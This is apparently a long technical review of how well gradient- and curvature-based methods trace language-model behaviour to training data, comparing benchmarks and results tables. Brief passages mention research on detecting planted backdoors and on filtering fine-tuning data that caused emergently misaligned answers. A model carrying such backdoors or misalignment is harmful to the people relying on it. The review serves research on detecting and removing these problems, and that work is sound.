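| AdamW-influence, full | 0.845 | – | – | – | – |
| AdamW-influence, reduced | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 | 170 | 138 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – | – | – |
| EK-FAC, full | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 3,444 | 139 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699 | 0.420 | 0.303 | 126 | 40 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 | 368 | 56 |

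On OLMo-3-7B, reduced AdamW-influence was much more accurate than full EK-FAC and took a twentieth of the time. In a run this short, accounting for the optimiser and the later steps apparently matters more than carefully approximating the final curvature.

Part of that advantage may come from AdamW-influence accounting for the learning rate at each step. The rate peaks early in the 16 steps and then falls linearly, so a sequence in one of the last batches moves the model much less than one near the start. EK-FAC computes every gradient at the final model and treats all positions in the training order alike. Multiplying each EK-FAC score by the learning rate of the step that used the example would show how much of the gap the learning rate explains, but Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

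The benchmark's lack of a dot product is a bigger gap. Wei and colleagues' derivation implies that a dot product should do best when there is little further training, and the benchmark used only 16 small steps. A dot product with Adam's scaling might have come close to the best methods in a fraction of the time. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about which of its seven configurations to use for short runs, but it can't show whether curvature helped any of them.

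Small differences in the table also mean little. With 50 sequences, the correlation of a random ranking with one query's effects has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Averaging over 64 queries reduces this by an unknown amount, because all the queries share the same 50 removals. Liu and colleagues used only one seed per model. They also ran a second implementation of EK-FAC, from Quirke and colleagues' library, and got nearly the same results (0.681 on GPT-2 and 0.432 on Qwen), so a bug in one library is unlikely to explain the method's moderate scores.

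The ranking of the methods changes with the model. SOURCE beat EK-FAC on GPT-2 but did clearly worse on Qwen, where it took almost eight hours. TrackStar was well behind compressed EK-FAC on GPT-2 but ahead of it on OLMo-3-7B. A developer with a 7-billion-parameter model would have learned little from a test on GPT-2 about which curvature approximation to choose.

Liu and colleagues compare dot products with curvature-based methods in a few examples that show how much each token of a training passage adds to the score. In one, Pythia-410M has to complete a sentence with Wilmington, the city where Michael Jordan went to school, and the training passage states this fact. The dot product gives the largest score to the word "in" and spreads smaller scores over the whole passage. K-FAC and EK-FAC give the largest score to the first part of the city's name and scores near zero to most of the text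 after the school's name. We would expect this if inverse curvature shrinks gradient directions that all text shares. However, these examples only illustrate the idea on a few selected passages, and they involve no retraining.

### LoRA models scored with and without curvature

*Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. The tool saves compressed gradients and K-FAC statistics while a LoRA model trains, instead of going through the data again afterwards. Measuring its accuracy required retraining hundreds of models, which was feasible only for a small LoRA transformer trained from scratch. The comparison also covers LogIX, the library that implements LoGra. Both tools compressed each side of a layer's gradient to eight dimensions, and the LDS is an average over five trained models.

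| Tool | Dot product | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Traceprop | 0.586 | 0.641 |
| LogIX, random projection | 0.588 | 0.639 |
| LogIX, projection onto steep directions | 0.579 | 0.629 |

Curvature adds about 0.05 to the score in every row. The standard deviation across the five models is larger, at 0.07 to 0.08, but the two scores in each row rise and fall together across models, so their difference is probably more stable than either score. Nautiyal gives no interval for this difference. A version of Traceprop that projects the whole gradient at once, without curvature, reached 0.597, which narrows the gap between the best dot product and the best curvature score to 0.044.

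The gain from curvature depends on the damping. The curvature results in the table use damping tuned on held-out examples. With LogIX's default damping, curvature improved the bottom row only from 0.579 to 0.593, less than a third of the gain with tuned damping. In the middle row, the default already gave 0.633. Someone who uses the default without tuning it could easily conclude that curvature barely matters.

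Random projection beat projection onto the steepest directions by 0.010, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005 to 0.015. The difference is small, but it is evidence against always keeping the steepest directions. EOGP's results on GPT-2, which used far more numbers per layer, were the opposite.

Nautiyal also tested pre-trained models, with less success. After a LoRA fine-tune of Pythia-160M on the sentiment dataset SST-2, no method had an LDS above 0.07. Traceprop with curvature scored 0.070 and LogIX 0.065. The highest score that noise allowed was estimated from ten subsets at 0.167 ± 0.321. Correcting the scores for noise would mean dividing by this ceiling, which can't be distinguished from zero. Nautiyal attributes the low scores to the pre-trained model already having the features it needs for this task, so that it hardly depends on any single example. If so, a better inverse would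 not have helped, because the retrained models contained almost no signal to predict.

Nautiyal fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA on 1,000 SST-2 examples and scored the data twice, once with gradients from the final model and once with gradients summed during training. This fine-tune gave slightly more signal, measured on 500 random subsets.

| Gradients | Dot product | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | 0.031 ± 0.067 | 0.097 ± 0.051 |
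| Added up during training | 0.087 ± 0.049 | 0.174 ± 0.066 |

TRAK, which includes an inverse curvature matrix, did two to three times as well as the dot product in both rows. Adding up gradients during training helped both methods by a similar amount. But the test used a single fine-tuning run, and Nautiyal notes that the gaps are all within roughly one standard deviation. The test is one of the few to compare the two kinds of score on a LoRA-tuned language model with random-subset retraining as the reference, and it only weakly favours curvature.

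The gap was much clearer when only a linear classifier was trained on top of a frozen GPT-2. The dot product then had an LDS of 0.21, and TRAK had 0.47 ± 0.04. This setup is a logistic regression, the case influence functions were designed for, and Koh and Liang had already found dot products misleading there. So curvature clearly helps where the theory holds, but its advantage is harder to measure once adapters inside the network are trained.

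Curvature made the detection of bad labels slightly worse. Self-influence without curvature, which amounts to ranking by gradient length, had an AUC of 0.795, and using TRAK's curvature lowered it to 0.781. On planted backdoors, hidden-state similarity beat every gradient method, as it did in Li, Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### Grammar and facts in pretraining data

*Under the Influence* compares three scores in models that it pretrains from scratch, so none of its results come from fine-tuning. It trains one GPT-2-type model on the full training text and another on the same text without any sentences that have a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun ("the boy hurt himself"). The queries are those that only the first model gets right. The removed sentences must have taught that model something about these queries, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences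 near the top.

This check worked well for grammar but badly for facts. With 5.6 billion training tokens, filtering lowered accuracy from 86% to 54% on words such as "anymore" that need a negative context. Removing the sentences behind known facts lowered accuracy by only about three percentage points. Only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other qualified as queries.

The study scores a pool of at least five million sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. It compresses the gradients and scales them to length one for all three methods, so its gradient similarity is closer to Grad-Cos than to a plain dot product. It ranks sentences by the difference between their scores for the correct query and for an incorrect version of it, such as "the boy hurt herself".

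K-FAC was best on all four grammatical phenomena, TrackStar was best on facts with K-FAC close behind, and gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. For constructions such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences had the target property. For facts, the best result was 35% on one corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. Since all three methods used length-one scaling, K-FAC's advantage can't come only from suppressing long gradients. This is therefore the clearest sign in a language model that the curvature itself improves retrieval.

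However, retrieving examples is a different task from predicting the effect of removing them. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, found the sentences with reflexive pronouns perfectly, while the best attribution method reached only 30%. The correct and incorrect queries in that test differ by a single word, so searching for that word is enough. Many of the examples K-FAC seemed to retrieve by mistake may also have influenced the model. Sentences such as "the boy hurt his knee" lack the reflexive pronoun but could still teach a model to match a pronoun to its noun. A method that ranked examples by their true effect would score lower for including them.

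About a fifth of K-FAC's top-ranked Wikipedia sentences for factual queries had no finite verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23." This is a side effect of length-one scaling, which gives such a fragment the same total weight as a full paragraph and concentrates that weight on the one name it contains.

In *Under the Influence*, the eigenvalue correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC did not clearly improve the results, although it had helped in every configuration of Hong's small networks. The findings may be compatible, because *Under the Influence* fits the curvature to compressed gradients, which could blur the eigenvalues that the correction is meant to fix. The experiment also used only one seed per training budget.

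### Ties in tests of behaviour

*Under the Influence* cites a fine-tuning study for the opposite result, that scores without curvature often match EK-FAC. The study is a 2025 workshop paper by Jaburi, Paulo and colleagues, *Mitigating Emergent Misalignment with Data Attribution*. As Quirke and colleagues describe it, the paper traced misaligned answers to the fine-tuning data that caused them. The query combined several answers to the same prompt, each weighted by how misaligned a language model judged it to be. Filtering the data by influence reduced misalignment as much as filtering with the WildGuard classifier, and sometimes more.

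Two rankings can tie in a test of this kind even if one is better at ordering individual examples. If a developer removes the top fifth of a dataset of 5,900 examples, swapping the first and the five-hundredth changes nothing, because both are removed. Only differences in which examples fall above the cut can affect the result, and these may not show up in a behaviour rate measured over a limited number of answers. Still, a tie means that someone who only wants to remove a large batch of bad data may not need curvature.

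EK-FAC has sometimes done better in tests that act on fewer examples, such as one in which Luo and colleagues chose responses to rewrite. The DATE-LM benchmark doesn't settle whether curvature improves attribution, since no method was best on every task.

### What the inverse adds to the running time

A modest improvement may still be worthwhile if it takes little extra time. For 1,024 training sequences and one query on Pythia-410M, Liu and colleagues' library took 41 seconds with compressed dot products and 58 seconds with compressed EK-FAC. Without compression, the times were 45 and 223 seconds. The relative difference is smaller for very large models, where computing the gradients takes most of the time. At 110 billion parameters, four H200 GPUs processed 6.9 sequences per second with compressed dot products and 5.6 with compressed EK-FAC.

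Collecting the statistics during training adds even less. On a LoRA fine-tune of Pythia-1B, Traceprop's gradient logging lengthened training by 0.9%, and its curvature statistics added a further 1.7%. On Pythia-6.9B the total was 11.3%, and Nautiyal could not establish why. These runs measured only time, so they don't show that the saved scores were accurate at that size.

Memory is the tighter limit for uncompressed curvature. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, Quirke and colleagues' library completed a full attribution for models of up to 72 billion parameters with dot products, but only up to 14 billion with EK-FAC. Compression avoids most of this memory use, but its effect on accuracy was inconsistent. In the 16-step test, compressed EK-FAC did slightly better than the full version on GPT-2, but its correlation was a quarter lower on OLMo-3-7B.

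### The results side by side

The curvature column below covers only methods that compare gradients through an inverse curvature matrix. It leaves out MAGIC, SOURCE and AdamW-influence, which follow each example's effect through training. The rows use different references, so scores are comparable only between the last two columns of the same row.

| Study | Model | Fine-tuned? | Reference | Best dot-product score | Best curvature score |
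|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2 | Yes | LDS, 400 retrained models | None | 0.257 (EK-FAC) |
| Vary and colleagues | GPT-2 | Yes, all weights | LDS, 400 subsets, five runs each | TracIn, plotted only | 0.464 (EK-FAC, ten models) |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2 | Yes, all weights, 16 steps | TSLOO, 50 removals | None | 0.699 (EK-FAC) |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Yes, all weights, 16 steps | TSLOO, 50 removals | None | 0.434 (EK-FAC) |
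| Liu and colleagues | OLMo-3-7B | Yes, all weights, 16 steps | TSLOO, 50 removals | None | 0.402 (EK-FAC) |
| Nautiyal | Small transformer | No, LoRA from scratch | LDS, five trained models | 0.597 | 0.641 (K-FAC) |
| Nautiyal | GPT-2 | Yes, LoRA | LDS, 500 subsets | 0.087 | 0.174 (TRAK) |
| Nautiyal | GPT-2, frozen | Linear classifier only | LDS, 500 subsets | 0.21 | 0.47 (TRAK) |
| Nautiyal | Pythia-160M | Yes, LoRA | LDS, close to noise | Not listed | 0.070 (K-FAC) |
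| *Under the Influence* | GPT-2 type, 5.6 billion tokens | No, pretraining | Top ten sentences with the target property | Lowest of three methods | 86% on the easiest grammar task (K-FAC) |

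## Do the loss, the tokens and the layers matter more than the curvature?

The studies in the table above compare ways of weighting gradients. A score also depends on which loss produces the gradients, which tokens contribute to them and which layers they cover. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that changing the loss and the choice of tokens could turn a nearly useless gradient dot product into a nearly perfect one, without using curvature.

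### Tracing invented facts

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark from invented facts, so a model can only have learned each fact from a known set of fine-tuning documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with rank-64 LoRA adapters on many versions of the data, which differed in the number of documents per fact, the number of facts, or whether they included misleading documents.

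In one task, the model learns 50 new functions that each return a fixed value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote up to 50 documents about each function, in styles such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A query reads "The output of f(67) is", where the function's name and the answer are both tokens added to the vocabulary. None of these documents use the query's wording. A harder version adds one distractor per document, a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the same answer but names a different function.

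The other task teaches rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue and one without goes to Cedar. The queries use new nouns, such as "valise", and new combinations of properties.

If N documents support a fact, Recall@N is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N. A random ranking scores about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The last two columns average over different values of N.

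| Method | Functions, N = 1 | Functions, N = 50 | With distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| LoGra | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| SOURCE | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Representation similarity | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
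| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

TRAK's recall collapses partly because its gradients are compressed. When Yu and colleagues projected them to 126,976 numbers instead of 4,000, recall at N = 50 was 0.51. Repetition also changes with N. Every run without distractors takes about 1,000 steps, so the model sees each document 200 times when there is one per fact, but four times when there are 50. The benchmark therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of more documents from the effect of seeing each one less often.

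The number of facts generally mattered less, except for EK-FAC, whose recall at N = 10 fell from 0.67 with 50 functions to 0.22 with 100.

### What text matching can and can't do

BM25 succeeds because a function's name appears only in the documents about that function. The method ranked up to 5,000 documents in about six seconds on a CPU, while the job that computed EK-FAC and the two plain gradient scores took 39 hours on an A100. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking for a model that had never seen the documents. Its advantage also depends on the dataset, and Yu and colleagues note that it trailed influence functions on the DATE-LM benchmark.

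Representation similarity did badly on the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, although it beat every gradient method in Li, Zhao and colleagues' tests. Many of the queries in those tests closely resembled the correct training examples. In the benchmark, the distractors resemble the query more than any other documents do, and representation similarity almost always ranked a function's distractors above its real sources.

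### Why cross-entropy hides what the model has learned

The usual training loss, −log p for a token with probability p, is called cross-entropy. Yu and colleagues replace it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), when they compute the training documents' gradients. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to p is −1/p, and that of the negative log-odds is −1/(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other and applying the chain rule gives

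∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p)·∇(negative log-odds)

For each token, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. If the model gives a token probability p = 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is 1% as long as the log-odds gradient. At p = 0.5, it is half as long. Using cross-entropy instead of log-odds therefore reduces the first token's weight relative to the second's by a factor of 50. The tokens that state a fact are often among those the model has learned best.

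Cross-entropy gradients correctly reflect what further training would do. If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.99, another step on it changes little, but the token may still have taught the model the fact. The two-parameter model showed the same mismatch. Log-odds gradients preserve the direction in which a token pushes the model, even after the push has become small. The resulting score is no longer the influence function for the loss used to train the model, so it has to be validated separately.

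### Keeping only the tokens that matter

Each document's gradient is an average over its tokens, so its score is an average of token scores. If only a few tokens state the fact, the rest can outweigh them in the average. The second repair is to average only the k highest token scores in each document.

A made-up example shows how the two repairs combine. Two documents have 100 tokens each. In the true source, five tokens state the answer, each with p = 0.99 and a log-odds score of 10, and the other 95 score zero. In an unrelated document, every token has p = 0.5 and a log-odds score of 0.04.

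| Loss and tokens | True source | Unrelated document |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Cross-entropy, top five | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Log-odds, top five | 10 | 0.04 |

Either repair alone ranks the true source first, and using both greatly widens its lead. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern for Grad-Dot on one model trained with distractors and 50 documents per function. Recall rose from 0.01 with cross-entropy and all tokens to 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone, and 1.00 with both.

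For one sorting rule, the highest-scoring tokens in a relevant document with cross-entropy were the names of items, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the highest-scoring tokens were the words naming the correct queue, and the document rose to 12th.

Irrelevant tokens are one problem with averaging, and document length is another. A distractor has about 12 tokens and a real document about 240, so dividing by length favours the distractor. With log-odds, summing the token scores instead of averaging them raised recall with distractors from 0.05 to 0.85 for Grad-Dot and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. Summing gets most of the benefit on this task without having to choose k, but it could favour long documents in a dataset where length varies for other reasons.

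In instruction tuning, the loss often covers only the answer's tokens, as in Kim and colleagues' work, but the few words that state a fact can still contribute little to the loss when the answer is long.

### TRAK's factor Q

TRAK already uses log-odds gradients, but it multiplies the score by a factor of 1 − π, which brings it closer to a score from cross-entropy gradients. For a document, π is the average probability the model gives to the tokens. These factors form the diagonal of a matrix called Q.

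In the datasets with distractors, the model had nearly memorised the real documents, so Q multiplied their scores by only 0.007 to 0.009. The model predicted the distractors less well, so Q multiplied their scores by 0.17 to 0.20, roughly 19 to 29 times as much, and TRAK's recall was zero. Dropping Q raised average recall to 0.24, or 0.40 with the larger projection. In the datasets without distractors, dropping Q raised average recall only from 0.36 to 0.37. Q hardly affects the documents' ranking if the model fits them all about equally well.

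### Curvature after the repairs

Using log-odds and the top ten tokens raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods that have token scores and normally use cross-entropy, with Grad-Dot gaining the most. The table compares Grad-Dot with EK-FAC before and after both changes, averaged across the different numbers of documents per fact.

| Task | Grad-Dot before | EK-FAC before | Grad-Dot after | EK-FAC after |
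|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.07 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

The function tasks become too easy after the repairs to show whether curvature still helps. On the sorting rules, curvature helps with five documents per rule, where EK-FAC leads Grad-Dot by 0.87 to 0.33, but not with 30, where Grad-Dot leads by 0.32 to 0.20. Curvature also lowered recall in one comparison that used compressed gradients. With distractors, LoGra's recall after the repairs was 0.74, while the same compressed gradients without curvature reached 0.93.

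Curvature and log-odds may partly correct the same problem, which is that cross-entropy gives small gradients to tokens the model has already learned. When Yu and colleagues kept cross-entropy and used only the top ten tokens, EK-FAC's recall with distractors was 0.87 and Grad-Dot's was 0.14. They estimated the curvature from squared cross-entropy gradients and used almost no damping. If the model has learned all the tokens that use some direction to p = 0.99, their gradients along it are 100 times smaller than with log-odds, and the curvature is 10,000 times smaller. Dividing by that curvature would more than make up for the smaller gradients. This explanation is untested, but it would account for why Grad-Dot needed log-odds so much more than EK-FAC did.

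### Removing documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues also tested the repairs by retraining on an existing dataset, FTRACE-TREX, which has 1.56 million fill-in-the-blank examples about real facts. They fine-tuned all the weights of mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter language model, and chose 50 facts it had learned from this data. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples and retrained with eight random seeds. Models retrained on the full dataset answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly. The table gives the drop in accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors of 2 to 4 points.

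| Method | Original score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | Not available |

For TRAK, "log-odds" means dropping Q. Its projection mixes the whole gradient, so it has no separate token scores.

Switching the loss to log-odds adds about 15 points to both Grad-Dot and EK-FAC. Curvature adds 23 points before the switch and 22 after it. In this test, curvature mattered somewhat more than the loss, and the two gains were almost independent. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference. This test is stronger evidence than the recall figures for a developer who wants to delete data, though the model was small and didn't use LoRA.

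The test also shows that BM25, which matches text, is a good way to find where a claim appears in the data but a poor guide to which examples the model needs to reproduce it. FTRACE-TREX lists the examples that state each fact, and BM25's selection included 76% of them. Removing that selection lowered accuracy by only 15 points, and removing every listed example lowered it by 9. EK-FAC with both repairs selected only 28% of the listed examples, but removing its selection lowered accuracy by 46 points. Some of the examples it found probably taught the model how to answer a type of question, since accuracy on other facts involving the same relations also fell, by 14 points.

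This also affects how to read the distractor results. Recall@N counts a distractor as an error, even though it has the query's exact format and ends in the right answer, so training on it may well make that answer more likely.

### How far the repairs are likely to carry over

The benchmark's models are unusually overtrained. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 49.5% for the original model to 31.5% for one trained on the functions and 19.7% for one trained with distractors. Log-odds should help most when a model has nearly memorised its training data, so a developer who fine-tunes more gently would probably gain less from using them.

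Every answer in the benchmark is also a single token. A real query may be a paragraph in which most tokens are unrelated to the behaviour in question, so the developer must also choose which query tokens to count. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the invented names make text matching unusually effective. They also point out that k is hard to set without known sources. Ten tokens worked well for the functions, but the sorting rules needed more.

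### Which layers find bad labels

Many developers compute gradients for only some layers to save time and memory. *First Is Better than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh et al., 2022) recommended using the first layer, the word embeddings. It argued that in later layers, large gradients from different training examples cancel out, so weights that barely change contribute large scores. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this with LoRA models and found little or no correlation between how much a layer's gradients cancelled out and how well its scores worked for filtering data.

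They took eight text classification datasets with up to 4,500 training examples each, flipped 20% of the labels and fine-tuned four models with adapters on the query and value matrices. They divided each model into embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers and the classification head. They scored the training examples using only one part at a time, each time removing the 30% with the lowest scores and retraining. They repeated every configuration with ten seeds.

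The win rate in the next table is the share of paired comparisons in which filtering with one part of the model gave higher test accuracy than filtering with another. Each cell gives the win rate for the dot product first, then for DataInf. Vitel and Chhabra compared each method only with itself here, so the table ranks layers, not methods.

| Part of the model | RoBERTa-large | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Mistral-7B |
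|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.54 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.40 / – | 0.50 / – |
| First quarter | 0.50 / 0.29 | 0.54 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.61 / 0.53 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.57 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.60 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.29 / 0.39 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.22 / 0.23 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Classification head | 0.17 / 0.36 | 0.17 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.20 / 0.20 |

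For the three larger models, the first half of the attention layers generally worked best and the classification head worst. On Mistral, the best layers gave 10% to 15% higher accuracy than the worst. But for RoBERTa, the smallest model, the embeddings worked best with the dot product, and the last quarter of its layers worked best with DataInf. Within the adapters, using the B matrices on the value projections identified the largest share of flipped labels.

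Choosing the right layers didn't always make filtering worthwhile. On Llama, no configuration beat removing a random 30% of the examples, even when filtering removed many of the flipped labels. The share of flipped labels removed was an imperfect guide to accuracy after retraining. When Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores in the usual way, the correlation between the two across layers and datasets was only 0.4 to 0.7.

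### Combining the layers' scores

An average over layers and validation examples lets one very large score outweigh many small ones. Suppose training example 1 scores −1, −1 and +5 on three validation examples, and training example 2 scores 0 on all three. The averages are 1 and 0, so example 2 looks worse, even though example 1 scores as harmful on two of the three validation examples.

Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives, Rank and Vote. Rank adds up each training example's positions in the separate rankings. In Vote, every layer and validation example gives k votes to the lowest-scoring training example, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. With k = 1, example 1 above gets two votes and example 2 gets one. Both methods ignore validation examples that the model misclassifies, which may account for part of any improvement.

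On Mistral, voting improved accuracy for the dot product and DataInf on most datasets but often lowered it for cosine similarity. Voting also changed which layers looked useful. Dot products from the classification head ranked 12th among the configurations on Mistral with averaging but tied for first with voting. On RoBERTa, they rose from 10th to second. The head's scores evidently contained information about the bad labels that averaging hid, so some of the apparent differences between layers reflect how well averaging works for each one.

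DataInf did well in this study, but it is often close to a dot product of gradients. The experiment shows that the choice of layers and averaging matter, but not whether they matter more than an accurate inverse of the curvature matrix, because it didn't include one.

### Selecting components instead of compressing them

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared using part of the gradient with compressing all of it. They used a fully fine-tuned OLMo model with 1.2 billion parameters and divided its gradient into 113 components, one for each weight matrix. They then paraphrased 988 of the model's training examples. For each paraphrase, they tested whether the cosine similarity of gradients under each method identified the original among five candidates with similar wording, where a random guess would be right 20% of the time.

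The full gradient was right 99.3% of the time on paraphrases, but 21.8% of the time when the model wrote its own answer to each paraphrased prompt. Hinterleitner and colleagues then built subsets of components by repeatedly adding the one that raised accuracy most. The best subsets reached 99.8% on the paraphrases, with less than 5% of the parameters, and about 36% on the model's own answers.

Random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarities almost exactly, so it made the same mistakes. It took over 900 GPU-hours across the sizes tested, and would have taken an estimated 300 with stored gradients, while selecting components took about four. Methods that project each layer from both sides, such as LoGra, would narrow this gap in compute.

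The jump from 21.8% to 36% probably overstates the benefit. Hinterleitner and colleagues selected components by their accuracy on the same queries they used to report the result, so some of the gain may be chance. It is also unclear whether the original example is the correct attribution in the harder version. A model fine-tuned on several large datasets could write its answer without relying on that example, and a low score for it would then be correct.

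The two studies also had different results for which parts of the model are most useful. On the model's own answers, Hinterleitner and colleagues found the middle layers least informative and the value projections slightly worse than guessing, at 19.8%. In Vitel and Chhabra's tests, the middle layers were often among the best, and the value projections' B matrices worked best for finding flipped labels. The studies tested different tasks, matching a text to its source and finding bad labels, and one trained adapters while the other trained all the weights. A subset of layers that works for one use of attribution may therefore fail for another.
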